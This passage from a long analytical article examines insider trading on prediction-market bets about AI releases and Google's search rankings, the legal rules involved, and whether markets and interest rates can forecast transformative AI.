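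The evidence is firmer in the case of an OpenAI employee whose dismissal WIRED reported in February 2026. According to the excerpt in Slashdot's *OpenAI Fires an Employee For Prediction Market Insider Trading*, a senior executive, Fidji Simo, told staff that the employee had used confidential company information on prediction markets, including Polymarket. OpenAI didn't name the employee or describe the trades, so outsiders can't connect them to the GPT-5.2 bets. The finding is OpenAI's, not a court's, and prosecutors don't seem to have brought charges in the months that followed. In late May, KIOS's *DOJ charges Google staffer over Polymarket trades netting $1.2 million* (2026) counted the Google case as only the second known federal prosecution over such trades, after one against a soldier.

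WIRED also reported an analysis of bets on OpenAI since March 2023 by Unusual Whales, a financial data platform. The analysis flagged 77 positions in 60 wallets, or blockchain trading accounts, based on factors such as the wallet's age, its trading history and the size of the stake. Some were bets on the release dates of GPT-5 and the video generator Sora. In the 40 hours before OpenAI launched its web browser, traders using 13 new wallets staked a total of $309,486 on the right outcome. In November 2023, two days after OpenAI removed Sam Altman as chief executive, someone used a new wallet to bet that he would return, made more than $16,000 and never bet from that wallet again.

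The figures make it likely that somebody knew about the browser in advance, but they are weaker evidence of insider trading in the other flagged bets. The 13 wallets may not belong to 13 insiders, because one person can open several and large bets attract imitators. KIOS reports that people on the messaging site Discord look for unusually large trades and encourage one another to copy them. Matt Saincome, the head of Unusual Whales, believes that insider trading is "happening all over the place", but to judge the whole list we would also need to know how many new wallets placed similar bets and lost.

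### The Google search rankings

The best-documented case comes from Google, although the bets were about search rankings, not AI. On 27 May 2026 the U.S. Attorney's Office for the Southern District of New York announced charges of commodities fraud, wire fraud and money laundering against Michele Spagnuolo, a Google software engineer living in Switzerland (*Google Employee Charged With Insider Trading*). Prosecutors allege he looked up confidential data behind Google's "Year in Search", an annual list of trending searches, and then traded on Polymarket under the name AlphaRaccoon. Between 15 October and 4 December 2025 he allegedly risked $2,754,092 and made about $1.2 million.

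These are allegations, and Spagnuolo asked the court on 2 September 2026 to dismiss the charges. According to Slashdot's *Google Engineer Accused of Polymarket Insider Trading Says He Was Just Gambling* (2026), he doesn't outright deny having made money from internal information. His lawyers argue that US commodities law doesn't cover such bets, that the United States has no authority over a foreigner who bets on a foreign platform, and that the information had no commercial value to Google.

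### What could the public have learned?

Prosecutors' figures give some idea of how wrong the prices were while AlphaRaccoon was buying. *Google Engineer Peeked at Year in Search Then Monetized Inside Info* (Lee, 2026) quotes the stakes and average prices of the largest bets. Each of the three below was a bet that a particular person would not be the most-searched of the year. The profits assume the account held every contract until it settled.

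| Who would not come first | Staked on NO | Average price of NO | Profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bianca Censori | $937,688 | $0.85 | about $165,000 |
| Pope Leo XIV | $613,587 | $0.56 | about $482,000 |
| Donald Trump | $509,149 | $0.90 | about $57,000 |

If AlphaRaccoon paid an average of 56 cents for NO on the Pope, then at some point in those seven weeks traders gave the Pope at least a 44% chance of coming first. The account bought about 1.1 million of these contracts, and the price was still far from $1 for much of that time. Kyle's insider also makes money by trading before the price reflects what he knows.

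The bets revealed even less about who would come first. When the Pope's price falls, readers can infer that somebody else is more likely to win, but not who. The winner was a singer called D4vd, to whom most traders gave almost no chance. AlphaRaccoon bet on him too, but CBS News' *Google employee accused of making over $1.2M on Polymarket through insider trading* reports a stake of only hundreds of dollars on his being among the most-searched people, compared with more than $2 million on the three contracts in the table.

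Inside information can also go out of date. Google's internal figures changed during the autumn, and AP's *Google employee charged with using confidential search data to make $1.2 million* (2026) reports that AlphaRaccoon first backed the rapper Kendrick Lamar and placed new bets when D4vd took the lead. Someone who copied only the first bet would have lost.

People may have learned more from watching the AlphaRaccoon account than from watching the price. Before Google published the results, one Discord user wrote that "AlphaRaccoon has alpha", meaning an informational advantage, and another advised a prospective bettor to look at the account. In Kyle's model, an insider can hide among other people's orders, but Polymarket's public records make an insider who keeps using one account easier to follow.

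The OpenAI bets gave much shorter notice. The GPT-5.2 accounts bet during the week before the release, and the browser wallets bet in the 40 hours before the launch. We can't judge from the size of a stake how much other people could have learned from it. If the 13 wallets paid 90 cents per contract, they made about $34,000, and anyone watching the price already had good reason to expect the browser. If they paid 30 cents, they made about $722,000, and a sharp rise in the price could have warned other people of the launch.

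Even then, probably few people could have used it. With 40 hours' notice, a rival could bring forward its own announcement and a customer could put off signing a contract, but the start-up owner who fears losing her customers couldn't rebuild her product. Hardly anyone would have cared who was about to top a list of searches, except other bettors and Google's competitors for advertising.

### Is paying insiders the point?

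Robin Hanson thinks paying insiders is the purpose of these markets. If a market exists to find out what people know, it seems perverse to exclude those who know most. Polymarket's chief executive, Shayne Coplan, used to say much the same. Gizmodo's *The Great Insider Trading Reckoning Reportedly Hits OpenAI* quotes him praising the site because it "creates this financial incentive to divulge information to the market".

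Critics reply that outsiders will stop trading if they keep losing to insiders. In Glosten and Milgrom's model, insiders make prices more accurate at outsiders' expense, as long as outsiders keep trading. If 20% of customers know that a release is coming, instead of 6%, the price typically takes about 25 orders instead of 280 to climb from 50 cents to 88. But an outsider who trades at the start loses an average of 10 cents instead of 3.

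So far, outsiders have kept trading. Bartlett and O'Hara's Kalshi records run to March 2026, after the GPT-5.2 bets and the news of the OpenAI dismissal. Market makers made money overall in the single-name markets where insiders are most likely. But these averages cover several years, so they can't show whether people became more cautious after those cases. The cases also mostly involved Polymarket, not Kalshi. A proper test would compare spreads and trading in contracts on AI releases before and after each case.

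The averages also don't show how much one insider can take. At their average profit in single-name markets, Kalshi's makers would have to trade about 63 million contracts to earn $1.2 million. The interest in AlphaRaccoon's account suggests that a suspected insider can even attract customers, but these customers want to bet on the same side as the insider, and each of them needs someone to take the other side.

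An insider's large order for NO lets more people buy YES, so some of the losers would probably not have found a trade without the insider. Defenders of insider trading can argue that the losers had chosen to bet anyway, and that a person who paid 44 cents for YES on the Pope would have lost the same 44 cents if an ignorant trader had taken the other side. That is true only if somebody else would have filled the order.

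Employers, by contrast, complain that the secret belongs to them. Google's case, according to prosecutors, is that publishing the rankings all at once attracts users and advertisers, and that an early leak spoils the effect. Hanson's argument therefore conflicts directly with the employer's interests. If an employee's trade moves the price enough to inform the public, it also leaks the secret to competitors. If the price doesn't move, the company loses little, but the public learns nothing and the employee has only taken money from other traders.

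How much that matters depends on the secret. A company has a reasonable claim to choose its own launch date, and the public loses little by waiting a few days. The company would have a weaker claim to secrecy if it were hiding a danger to the public. But a market would be a poor way to expose that danger, because an employee trading on it earns the most by keeping quiet until she has finished buying.

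Critics also worry that insiders will change the outcome they are betting on. The theorems about information aggregation assume that traders can't affect the outcome, but employees of an AI company can affect when it releases a model. Suppose a manager bought 100,000 NO contracts, at 40 cents each, on whether her company will release a model by 31 December. If the release was planned for that day, delaying it by one day would earn her $60,000. She could do this by finding another bug to fix or scheduling a review for January. One employee can usually delay a launch more easily than speed it up, so this kind of manipulation would probably favour NO.

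US regulators have dealt with one case of this kind. Akin Gump's *CFTC Targets George Santos for Manipulative Trading* describes the CFTC's finding that Santos, a former congressman, traded a contract connected with the State of the Union address although he could influence the outcome. The CFTC also found that he made misleading statements about his travel plans to push the price in favour of whichever side he held at the time. His trades gave him a reason to mislead the public about his plans rather than inform it.

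Hanson's argument seems strongest when the public badly needs the information, the insider can't change the outcome, and someone, such as a sponsor, has agreed to pay. None of the known cases fits this description, because the public gained very little and other traders paid. Critics predicted that outsiders would leave the markets, but that hasn't happened yet. The danger of manipulation and the loss of employers' secrets are better reasons for a ban.

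### What US law forbids

US commodities law allows some trades by people who know more than others. Debevoise's *DOJ and CFTC Bring First-Ever Prediction Markets Insider Trading Charge* (2026) describes the charge against Spagnuolo under section 6(c)(1) of the Commodity Exchange Act and the CFTC's Rule 180.1. Prosecutors have to show that he traded for personal gain on important non-public information obtained in breach of a duty. The analyst who studies job adverts has no such duty, but the engineer who promised to keep her employer's plans secret does. If her employer gave her permission to trade, she might not be breaking Rule 180.1, though she could still be breaking the exchange's rules.

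The rule applies only if the contracts are "swaps", a legal category of derivatives. An event contract qualifies only if the event is "associated with a potential financial, economic, or commercial consequence". Sidley's *Prediction Market “Insider Trading” Revisited* (2026) argues that this is hard to prove for the search rankings, which seem to affect mainly Google's own revenue. Prosecutors may find it easier to prove for the release of a leading AI model, because a release can change the sales of many other companies.

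Two rulings by federal judges in New York in late 2026 show that the question is unsettled. On 26 October, one judge refused to dismiss charges against a US soldier accused of betting on the capture of Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro. According to Legal 500's *Court Allows First Prediction Market Insider Trading Prosecution To Proceed* (2026), the judge held that the Commodity Exchange Act covers trading on misappropriated information, but left for trial whether the contracts were swaps.

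Two weeks later, another judge found that the sports contracts of an exchange called Novig were not swaps, and that New York could apply its gambling laws to them. The Block's *New York federal judge denies Novig's injunction bid* (2026) quotes a gaming lawyer who counted ten rulings on sports prediction markets by federal courts in the region, all in favour of the states. These decisions don't settle whether contracts on company news are swaps. If courts decided that those contracts weren't, the CFTC's rule on insider trading wouldn't apply to them.

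Prosecutors could still charge an insider with wire fraud, which doesn't require a swap but does require that the insider took money or property. Confidential information doesn't always count as property. In July 2025 an appeals court overturned the conviction of Nathaniel Chastain, a former executive of the digital-art marketplace OpenSea, who had traded on his knowledge of which works the company would feature on its homepage. According to Sidley, the court held that confidential business information is property only if it has economic value to the business. The Google complaint therefore details what an early leak would cost the company. An AI company could probably make a similar case about a coordinated launch.

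It is also unclear how far US law reaches abroad. Spagnuolo is an Italian citizen who was living in Zurich. Polymarket is based in New York, but its main market is closed to US customers and nominally run by a company in Panama. If his lawyers win on this point, an AI company's overseas staff would have less to fear from US prosecutors, even if they traded on the same information as colleagues in California.

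The CFTC sued Spagnuolo on the day he was criminally charged, seeking penalties, the return of profits and a ban on trading. Its chairman, Michael Selig, said in a statement published by InGame that the agency would not tolerate insider trading "regardless of the technology or platform". Law360's *CFTC Weighs In On Criminal Case Over Soldier's Maduro Bet* reports that the agency also got permission to argue against dismissing the charges over the Maduro bets.

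### What exchanges and employers forbid

The exchanges have their own rules, which can apply even where the law is uncertain. Kalshi says it bans insider trading, and in February 2026 it excluded two people it accused of the practice, one of them a video editor for the YouTube star MrBeast. Polymarket has moved away from Coplan's earlier enthusiasm. According to AP, it rewrote its rules in 2026 to bar people from trading a contract if they might have confidential information about it or could influence the outcome. Read literally, this rule would keep most of an AI company's staff from trading contracts on its next release, including those who have only heard gossip about it.

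Such a rule is hard to enforce on a site where accounts don't show their owners' names. Investigators can trace payments on the blockchain, as the FBI did in the Google case. The criminal complaint also relies heavily on the fact that trades followed visits to an internal Google tool. But such investigations take time. Traders were publicly asking in December 2025 whether AlphaRaccoon worked at Google, and prosecutors didn't announce charges until the end of May, long after the contracts had settled.

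Checking where traders work is one way to stop insiders earlier. Sidley reports that a leading exchange announced in June 2026 that certain users would have to verify their employer before trading in markets with a higher risk of insider trading or manipulation. This should stop an employee from trading under her own name, but it won't catch her flatmate or a contractor's cousin. The fraternity members who reportedly bet on Jeff Bezos's Super Bowl plans, for example, would have passed the check.

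AI companies already forbid this kind of trading. OpenAI's policy bars staff from using its confidential information for personal gain, including on prediction markets. Google put Spagnuolo on leave and said that using its data to bet was a serious breach of its policies. It also said that he had found the data with a tool available to all employees, so many other employees could have done the same.

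Debevoise advises companies to extend their trading policies to prediction markets, treat product launches as confidential, and consider limiting and recording access to sensitive data. Limiting access could affect prices even if nobody breaks a rule. A company that fears leaks will tell fewer people its launch date, so fewer people could reveal it, whether by trading or by other means.

### Prices without the staff

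If the rules work, prices exclude what the best-informed people know. Suppose the AI company's whole staff knows that the release has slipped to February and obeys the rules. YES can stay at 60 cents until the company announces the delay. Outsiders can trade with less fear of losing to an employee, so spreads should narrow and the analyst has a better chance of earning back the cost of her research. But she can use only public evidence, which may give no sign of a delay.

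The rules will probably deter some insiders and not others. An employee who trades under her own name risks her job and, if the CFTC's view of the law prevails, up to ten years in prison. The four GPT-5.2 accounts made an average of little more than $3,000 each, a poor reward for that risk. Someone with an anonymous wallet in another country, or a friend of an employee, may be less worried. Some inside information will therefore still get into prices, but people reading those prices will have trouble telling it apart from a rumour or from a crowd copying a guesser's large bet.

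## Can markets forecast AI developments that are years away?

A contract on an AI company's next release settles within months, and some of the company's staff already know the answer. Markets on questions about the 2030s attract little money, even though experts disagree widely about how soon AI will do most people's jobs and so should have plenty to bet on. One reason is that a bet ties up the stake until the contract settles.

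### The cost of waiting

Suppose an event contract pays $1 in five years. A trader thinks the event has a 30% chance of happening, and she can earn 4% a year elsewhere without risk. A dollar invested at 4% grows to about $1.22 in five years, so she divides her expected payout by 1.22. She expects a YES contract to pay 30 cents on average, so she will pay at most 25 cents for it today. She expects a NO contract to pay 70 cents on average, so she will pay at most 58 cents for it, which requires YES to cost at least 42 cents. She therefore won't trade when YES costs between 25 and 42 cents, even if that price differs from her 30% estimate.

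The interest given up can also keep two people who disagree from trading. The buyers of YES and NO together put up $1 and get $1 back, when they could have had $1.22 by earning 4% a year for five years. Both can expect to beat the 4% only if their probabilities are more than 22 percentage points apart. If one thinks the event is 50% likely and the other thinks it is 30% likely, they won't trade, because the first will pay no more than 41 cents for YES and the second won't take the other side at a price below 42 cents.

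| Years to run | She buys YES below | She buys NO when YES is above | Disagreement needed for a trade |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $0.29 | $0.33 | 4 points |
| 2 | $0.28 | $0.35 | 8 points |
| 5 | $0.25 | $0.42 | 22 points |
| 10 | $0.20 | $0.53 | 48 points |

The figures assume that there are no fees, that traders don't mind risk, and that nobody has a better investment than the 4%. If both traders expect to make 10% a year from shares in chip makers, their probability estimates have to differ by 61 percentage points for a five-year contract to be worth trading.

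This makes low prices on distant events especially unreliable. Suppose everyone knows that an event can't happen within five years, but YES trades at 10 cents. Anyone who buys NO at 90 cents is certain to make money, but only about 2.1% a year, so it isn't worth correcting the price.

A trader can sell her contract before it ends if other people come to agree with her, though she is then betting on their opinions as well as on the event. A deadline also tends to push up the price of YES, because YES holders can be paid early while NO holders always have to wait until the deadline.

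An exchange can remove much of the cost by paying interest on the money behind open contracts. At 4% the trader's gap disappears, and at 3% it shrinks from about 18 cents to about five. Interest on idle cash doesn't help, because she stops earning it when she buys a contract. In 2024 Kalshi began paying interest on open positions as well as cash, and Polymarket later offered 4% a year on positions in selected long-running markets. Where an exchange pays a competitive rate, the cost of waiting is no longer a good explanation for a badly wrong price.

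### Agreeing on what happened

Traders in a long-term contract also have to predict how the exchange will interpret the contract's wording years later. Suppose a trader is sure that an event will happen within five years, but thinks there is a 10% chance the exchange will rule that it didn't. If the exchange pays no interest on her stake, she should pay no more than 74 cents for YES.

*We need well-capitalized prediction markets for AI impacts*, a 2026 proposal for sponsored markets, gives the example "By 2030, will AI have caused Cheerios sales to double?" Nobody can observe what sales would have been without AI, so nobody can settle the question. A market could settle a contract on whether employment in a given occupation falls below a stated number, because the US Bureau of Labor Statistics publishes such numbers every year. But bookkeeping jobs, for example, might disappear for reasons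 unrelated to AI, so this contract would be easier to settle but less informative about AI's effects.

Benchmarks look more precise, and the proposal suggests contracts on ARC-AGI-3, a set of puzzle environments that people can solve but that were long very difficult for AI systems. On 3 September 2026, the ARC Prize Foundation reported that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% on this benchmark with the foundation's standard harness, the software through which a model takes the test, and 99.9% with a harness that used memory-management features designed by OpenAI. A contract on whether any model would reach 90% by the end of that month could have settled either way unless it specified the harness.

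### Bets on catastrophe

If a contract pays out when humanity goes extinct, the buyer of YES can't collect when she is right, so YES is worth nothing to her even if she puts the chance of extinction at 50%. The people with a reason to trade are those who expect humanity to survive, and they all want NO. A YES price of 2 cents therefore wouldn't mean that traders put the chance of extinction at 2%. A lesser disaster might leave the winner alive, but to collect anything useful she would still need the exchange to be in business and the dollar to be worth something.

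A pessimist can bet on human extinction by borrowing, because she gets the money while she can still spend it. The interest rate is the price of the bet. Chow, Halperin and Mazlish, who made an argument about AI and interest rates on the Effective Altruism Forum in January 2023, give the example of someone who sees a 50% chance that humanity will be extinct next year. If she borrows $10 at no interest, she expects to repay only $5 on average, because half the time she will be dead. She gains by borrowing at any rate below 100%. At 100% she would owe $20, or $10 on average, which is what she borrowed.

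### The forecast in interest rates

Chow and colleagues argue that if investors expected transformative AI, real interest rates (what lenders earn after inflation) would be high. A later academic version, *Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing* (Chow, Halperin and Mazlish, 2023), divides transformative AI into two cases. Aligned AI makes the world economy grow by more than 30% a year, and unaligned AI causes human extinction. People who expect either case have less reason to save. Those who expect to be far richer in ten years would rather spend more now, while they are comparatively poor, and those who expect to be dead have no use for savings. Fewer people then want to lend and more want to borrow, so interest rates rise.

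Economists express this with the Ramsey rule:

r = ρ + σg

Here r is the real interest rate and g is the economy's growth rate. ρ measures how much people discount the future, including for the chance that they won't be alive, and σ measures how strongly they prefer to spread their consumption evenly over time. If ρ is 1% and σ is 1, growth of 2% gives a real rate of 3%, and growth of 30% gives a real rate of 31%. The US 30-year real rate was 1.6% at the end of 2022, and no real rate in the historical data that Chow and colleagues used exceeded 5%.

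Since nobody is certain about future growth, they put probabilities into a fuller version of the rule. Their baseline came from the AI researcher Ajeya Cotra, whose forecast implied a 45% chance of transformative AI by 2043. The model gave these increases in the 30-year real rate:

| Chance of transformative AI | Increase in the rate |
|---|---|
| 10% by 2043 | 0.5 points |
| 20% by 2043 | 1.1 points |
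| 45% by 2043 | about 3 points |
| 50% by 2032 | 6.5 points |
| 50% by 2027 | 13 points |

The baseline assumed a 15% chance that transformative AI would be unaligned. Changing that chance to zero or 100% left the predicted interest rate between 5.8% and 6.3%. Even if interest rates reflected everything investors knew, we therefore couldn't use them to tell whether investors expected prosperity or extinction.

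Chow and colleagues concluded that investors gave a very low probability to transformative AI within ten years and not a high one even within 30 to 50. The first conclusion is much safer than the second. Their model predicts a 30-year rate of 2.8% if there is no chance of transformative AI, but the actual rate was 1.6%. This error of 1.2 points is larger than the effect of a 20% chance by 2043. They reply that the model is known to overpredict the level of rates and that only the differences matter. But anyone trying to infer a probability from a rate of 1.6% has to know what the rate would have been without AI, and the model can't estimate that to within a point.

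They also present evidence that higher real interest rates have tended to precede faster growth over the following 10 to 20 years in the United States, Britain, Australia and Canada. The academic version finds a similar link using professional forecasts from 89 countries. None of this evidence comes from an economy growing by 30% a year, so applying it to transformative AI requires a long extrapolation.

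Chow and colleagues point out that unaligned AI would make shares worthless, while aligned AI would raise both companies' future profits and the interest rate at which investors discount them. A chip maker's high share price could therefore be consistent with almost any view of when transformative AI will arrive.

### Can a few informed investors move the rate?

If interest rates were far too low, anyone who knew it could make a lot of money. When rates rise by one percentage point, a bond with a duration of 20 years loses about 20% of its value, so a three-point rise would cut its value by about 60%. Chow and colleagues estimate that investors who bet against US government bonds could make about $1 trillion from such a rise. They think professional investors would be unlikely to pass up so much profit.

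Critics replied that investors who expected transformative AI soon were too few to move the rate. These investors probably controlled less than $1 trillion, and those who acted on their views mostly bought shares in chip and cloud companies, which offered higher potential returns than a bet on interest rates. If any bet against government bonds, investors who disagreed would readily take the other side.

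In reply, Chow and colleagues pointed out that prices can change without trading, and cited the no-trade theorem. But in Milgrom and Stokey's model, a price moves without trade because everyone infers the evidence from the price and agrees on how strong it is. Investors have all seen the same AI models, and many don't agree that these make 30% growth likely. The theorem therefore gives no reason to expect bond prices to move when most bondholders are unpersuaded.

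Chow and colleagues themselves suggest thinking of asset prices, crudely, as a wealth-weighted average of investors' views. Suppose that investors with 3% of the money had given transformative AI a 50% chance by 2027, and everyone else had given it none. Based on the first group's views, the 30-year rate should have been 13 percentage points higher, but the average would have risen by only about 0.4 points, which hardly anyone would have noticed.

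Informed investors could borrow to place larger bets, but they have less reason to do so than one might infer from the $1 trillion. A bet against bonds pays off before transformative AI arrives only if other investors change their minds in time. If they don't, the investor may be dead by the time she would have profited, or so rich that the profit hardly matters to her. Someone convinced that transformative AI is near may do better to spend her savings, and one household's spending has no visible effect on interest rates. Chow and colleagues acknowledge that the market might never correct itself if AI killed everyone overnight, but they think this requires both a very sudden catastrophe and unusually inattentive investors.

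Another objection is that the investors who set bond prices may never have thought about the question. A commenter on Chow, Halperin and Mazlish's *Against using stock prices to forecast AI timelines* observed that no analyst gets paid to find out whether the chance of the world ending is 1% or 10%. An analyst can make her employer rich by finding an underpriced company, but if she finds that the world may end, she can only advise her clients to spend more. Grossman and Stiglitz identified the same problem, that people need a reward for doing research. It is probably the best reason to doubt that interest rates reflected a considered forecast in 2023.

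The two sides also argued about Covid-19. US share prices began to crash on 20 February 2020, weeks after some of the critics had started to prepare for a pandemic. Defenders of the market replied that the virus was not clearly spreading in several countries outside China until about 21 February, and that few forecasters had been confident of a global disaster in January. The market was at most a few weeks late, and a pandemic is a much more familiar kind of event than transformative AI.

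### What has happened to rates since

Real rates have since risen a good deal. In February 2026, the US Treasury sold 30-year inflation-protected bonds at a real yield of 2.473%, according to its *Treasury Auction Results* (2026). The yield at the August auction was 2.973%, which Tipswatch's *30-year TIPS reopening gets real yield of 2.973%* (2026) describes as the highest in nearly 25 years. By 23 November, the yield was 3.19%, according to *US-Anleihen* (2026), a market report on the German site aktiencheck.de. That is about 1.6 percentage points above the level at the end of 2022. If AI caused the whole rise, it would correspond in Chow and colleagues' model to a 20% to 45% chance of transformative AI by 2043.

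But there are plenty of other explanations for the rise in yields. Richter (2026), in *30-Year Treasury Yield still 5.06%, 30-Year TIPS Yield Highest since 2010 Reintroduction*, blames fears of inflation, growing government debt and the end of the Federal Reserve's bond purchases, which had pushed the yield down to −0.6% at the end of 2021. A Reuters columnist suggested in 2026 that bond investors might at last be responding to companies' huge spending on AI. Borrowing for that spending would raise rates whether or not investors expect 30% growth. Kirchner, in *What's not to like about rising bond yields?*, thinks Halperin might still find the rise too small for a technology that is about to transform the economy.

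Economists have tried to isolate the effect of AI by measuring how bond yields change when companies release new models. In *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?*, Andrews and Farboodi (2026) studied 30 release dates from Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI between November 2022 and December 2025. Yields fell by more than 0.1 percentage points on average at some maturities and stayed lower for about six weeks, whereas under the simple theory good news about AI should have raised long-term yields. The fall was concentrated around releases after which Metaculus forecasters expected general AI sooner.

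Under a standard model, this means the average release lowered investors' forecast of annual consumption growth by about 0.05 points, or lowered the annual probability of an extreme outcome, good or bad, by about 0.1 points. It seems odd that faster AI progress would make either extinction or abundance less likely, and Andrews and Farboodi discuss other explanations. AI may enrich people who save most of what they earn, which would increase demand for safe bonds. It may also improve the government's finances, making its bonds safer. They conclude that investors take the possibility of transformative AI seriously, but that the data can't show what investors expect it to do.

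Björkegren (2025), in *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI*, gives a reason for more caution. He added open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, bringing the total to 47. Yields fell by about 0.1 points around the median release of a closed model and rose by about as much around the median release of an open one, leaving a net effect close to zero. The technology is much the same in both, so a general expectation of growth or extinction can't easily explain the difference. He also found that the change in yields didn't differ meaningfully depending on which way the Metaculus forecast moved. Investors may care about who will profit from AI, or the release dates may have coincided with other news, but it is hard to tell from a few dozen releases in three years.

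Christensen and Rudebusch (2026), in *Can Fiscal, AI, or Monetary News Explain the Rise in r*?*, examined the rise of about one percentage point since 2020 in the natural rate of interest, the real rate that would prevail once temporary disturbances had passed. Over the three-day windows around AI releases, the rate fell by a total of 0.23 to 0.35 percentage points. They attribute about a fifth of the rise to news about government budgets and none of it to Federal Reserve meetings, and they call the rise a puzzle. Investors could be learning about AI gradually, on days when no company releases a model, and this method would miss it.

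Experts disagree even about whether AI would raise or lower interest rates. Christensen and Rudebusch quote a Federal Reserve governor, Michael Barr, who has raised his estimate of the natural rate of interest because of higher productivity. The Fed's chair, Kevin Warsh, expects AI to hold prices down, which would allow lower rates. Maresca (2025), in *Strategic Wealth Accumulation Under Transformative AI Expectations*, predicts that people who expected AI to take over paid work would compete to own wealth before that happened, pushing one-year rates to between 10% and 16%.

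Rates of 3% suggest that few investors with much money are confident of explosive growth or extinction within a few years. They are much less informative about whether investors put the chance over the next 20 years at 5% or 25%, which is what most people want to know.

### AI questions and expert panels

Prediction markets could cover AI directly, but most real-money markets on AI cover only the near future. *We need well-capitalized prediction markets for AI impacts* describes Polymarket's AI questions as coarse, and gives "Which company has the best AI model by the end of June?" as an example. Schwarz's audit, described earlier, found only about $25 million of trading on AI across Polymarket and Kalshi in more than two years. Contracts on release dates respond to news, but often late. Björkegren notes that a market on which week GPT-5 would be released began to move on 3 August 2025, four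 days before the launch.

People who want to forecast further ahead mostly use Metaculus or Manifold, where nobody has to lock up real money for years. Chow and colleagues argue that the usual case for trusting market prices doesn't apply to these sites, because nobody can make a fortune by correcting a mistake. That is true, but in real-money markets that don't pay interest, the cost of waiting for a payout also keeps people from correcting mistakes. A forecaster on Metaculus who thinks the right figure is 30% can enter 30% without tying up money.

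In late July 2026, about 1,800 Metaculus forecasters had a median date of August 2028 for "weakly general AI", and about 1,900 had a median of October 2032 for the "first general AI system". *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), from the Forecasting Research Institute, which runs a standing panel of experts, reports much later dates. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that artificial general intelligence exists. If that happens, the median date was 2050 for experts and 2047 for superforecasters. The experts' figures imply roughly a 40% chance of such agreement by 2050.

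Much of the difference may come from definitions. The institute asked its panel about AI that outperforms a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation. Someone could consistently accept both dates if she thought AI would meet Metaculus's criteria many years before it could do all of those jobs that well.

*What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research...* (2026) reports that recent benchmark results suggest the median expert is substantially underestimating progress. This is a reason to move the panel's dates earlier, but the results don't show how much earlier, because a model can pass a benchmark years before companies can use it to replace a professional.

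Forecasts of general AI have changed a lot as evidence has come in. Cotra's median date for transformative AI moved from 2050 in her 2020 analysis to 2040 two years later. Björkegren found that Metaculus dates tended to move earlier around the release of new models, whether open or closed. This pattern can mean that forecasters keep underestimating progress, but it can also arise when they forecast well, because their dates should drift later in quiet periods and jump earlier when there is news of progress. Changes in a forecast are therefore weaker evidence of bias than a comparison of the forecast with results.

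More trading would not have given these forecasters the information they lacked. Ostrovsky's theorem assumes that traders together know enough to settle the question, which isn't true of a contract on general AI by 2032. Researchers might know how the next model performs, and chip makers might know how many processors their customers have ordered. Pooling all of this might raise a well-founded estimate from 30% to 40%. The best possible market would then price the contract at 40 cents, and the remaining uncertainty would be about discoveries and decisions that nobody has made yet. A market can still pay traders to look for more information, if the reward is large enough.

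### What would a subsidy cost?

When Polymarket had about 25 AI markets, an active trader on the site proposed raising $55,000 to pay people who posted competitive offers in ten AI markets, at $30 a day per market for six months. Polymarket was already paying an average of $17,000 a day for such offers across the site, but only $5 a day on a question about whether AI would win a gold medal at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad. The trader expected the payments to attract the site's most successful traders, who ignore markets where they can't stake much. He stood to gain from the payments himself, but offered not to trade in those markets if donors objected.

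The rewards would go to people who post offers, not to those who buy a contract and wait five years for the result. Thirty dollars a day is about $11,000 a year, enough to pay 4% interest on roughly $274,000 of stakes. A sponsor of a small market could therefore afford to pay traders interest instead, and on a site that pays none, this might do more good than narrowing the spread.

*We need well-capitalized prediction markets for AI impacts* asks AI companies, other technology firms and charitable donors to sponsor contracts on AI capabilities, and on employment and wages in particular occupations one, two and five years ahead. A student could use the prices to choose a career, and a government could use them to decide which retraining courses to fund. If the prices implied rapid progress in AI but little change in employment, they would show that traders expected companies to adopt AI slowly.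 Polymarket already lets sponsors reward people who improve a market's liquidity.

According to the proposal, nobody knows how much sponsorship such markets would need. Its supporters have sought $250,000 for a four-month study and estimate that the full project would cost about $10 million. The Bureau of Labor Statistics covers about 830 occupations, so forecasting employment in all of them at all three horizons would take almost 2,500 contracts. The full $10 million would provide about $4,000 per contract, less than the $5,000 that the analyst's research cost in the earlier examples. The sponsors would therefore have to choose a small number of questions, and the five-year contracts would need the most money because of the cost of waiting.

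They could also pay forecasters directly. Metaculus runs a tournament on AI and employment with $30,000 in prizes for accuracy and $5,000 for useful comments. It also pays a team of professional forecasters to publish their predictions and reasons. The proposal's objections are that survey participants have nothing to lose by being wrong, and that Metaculus contests have few participants and small prizes. But $10 million would pay for much larger prizes, and participants wouldn't have to lock up their savings. In the experiments on world politics described earlier, team polls did at least as well as markets. It would make sense to run both on the same questions before committing most of the money to markets.

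Sponsors also have to decide whom to admit. One commenter on the proposal warned that a few large sponsors with similar views could produce a price that suggests confidence but contains no new information. The project's supporters are considering whether to exclude employees of leading AI companies. Losing their knowledge would matter more for a one-year contract on AI capabilities than for a five-year contract on bookkeepers' jobs, about which an AI researcher may know no more than an accountant.
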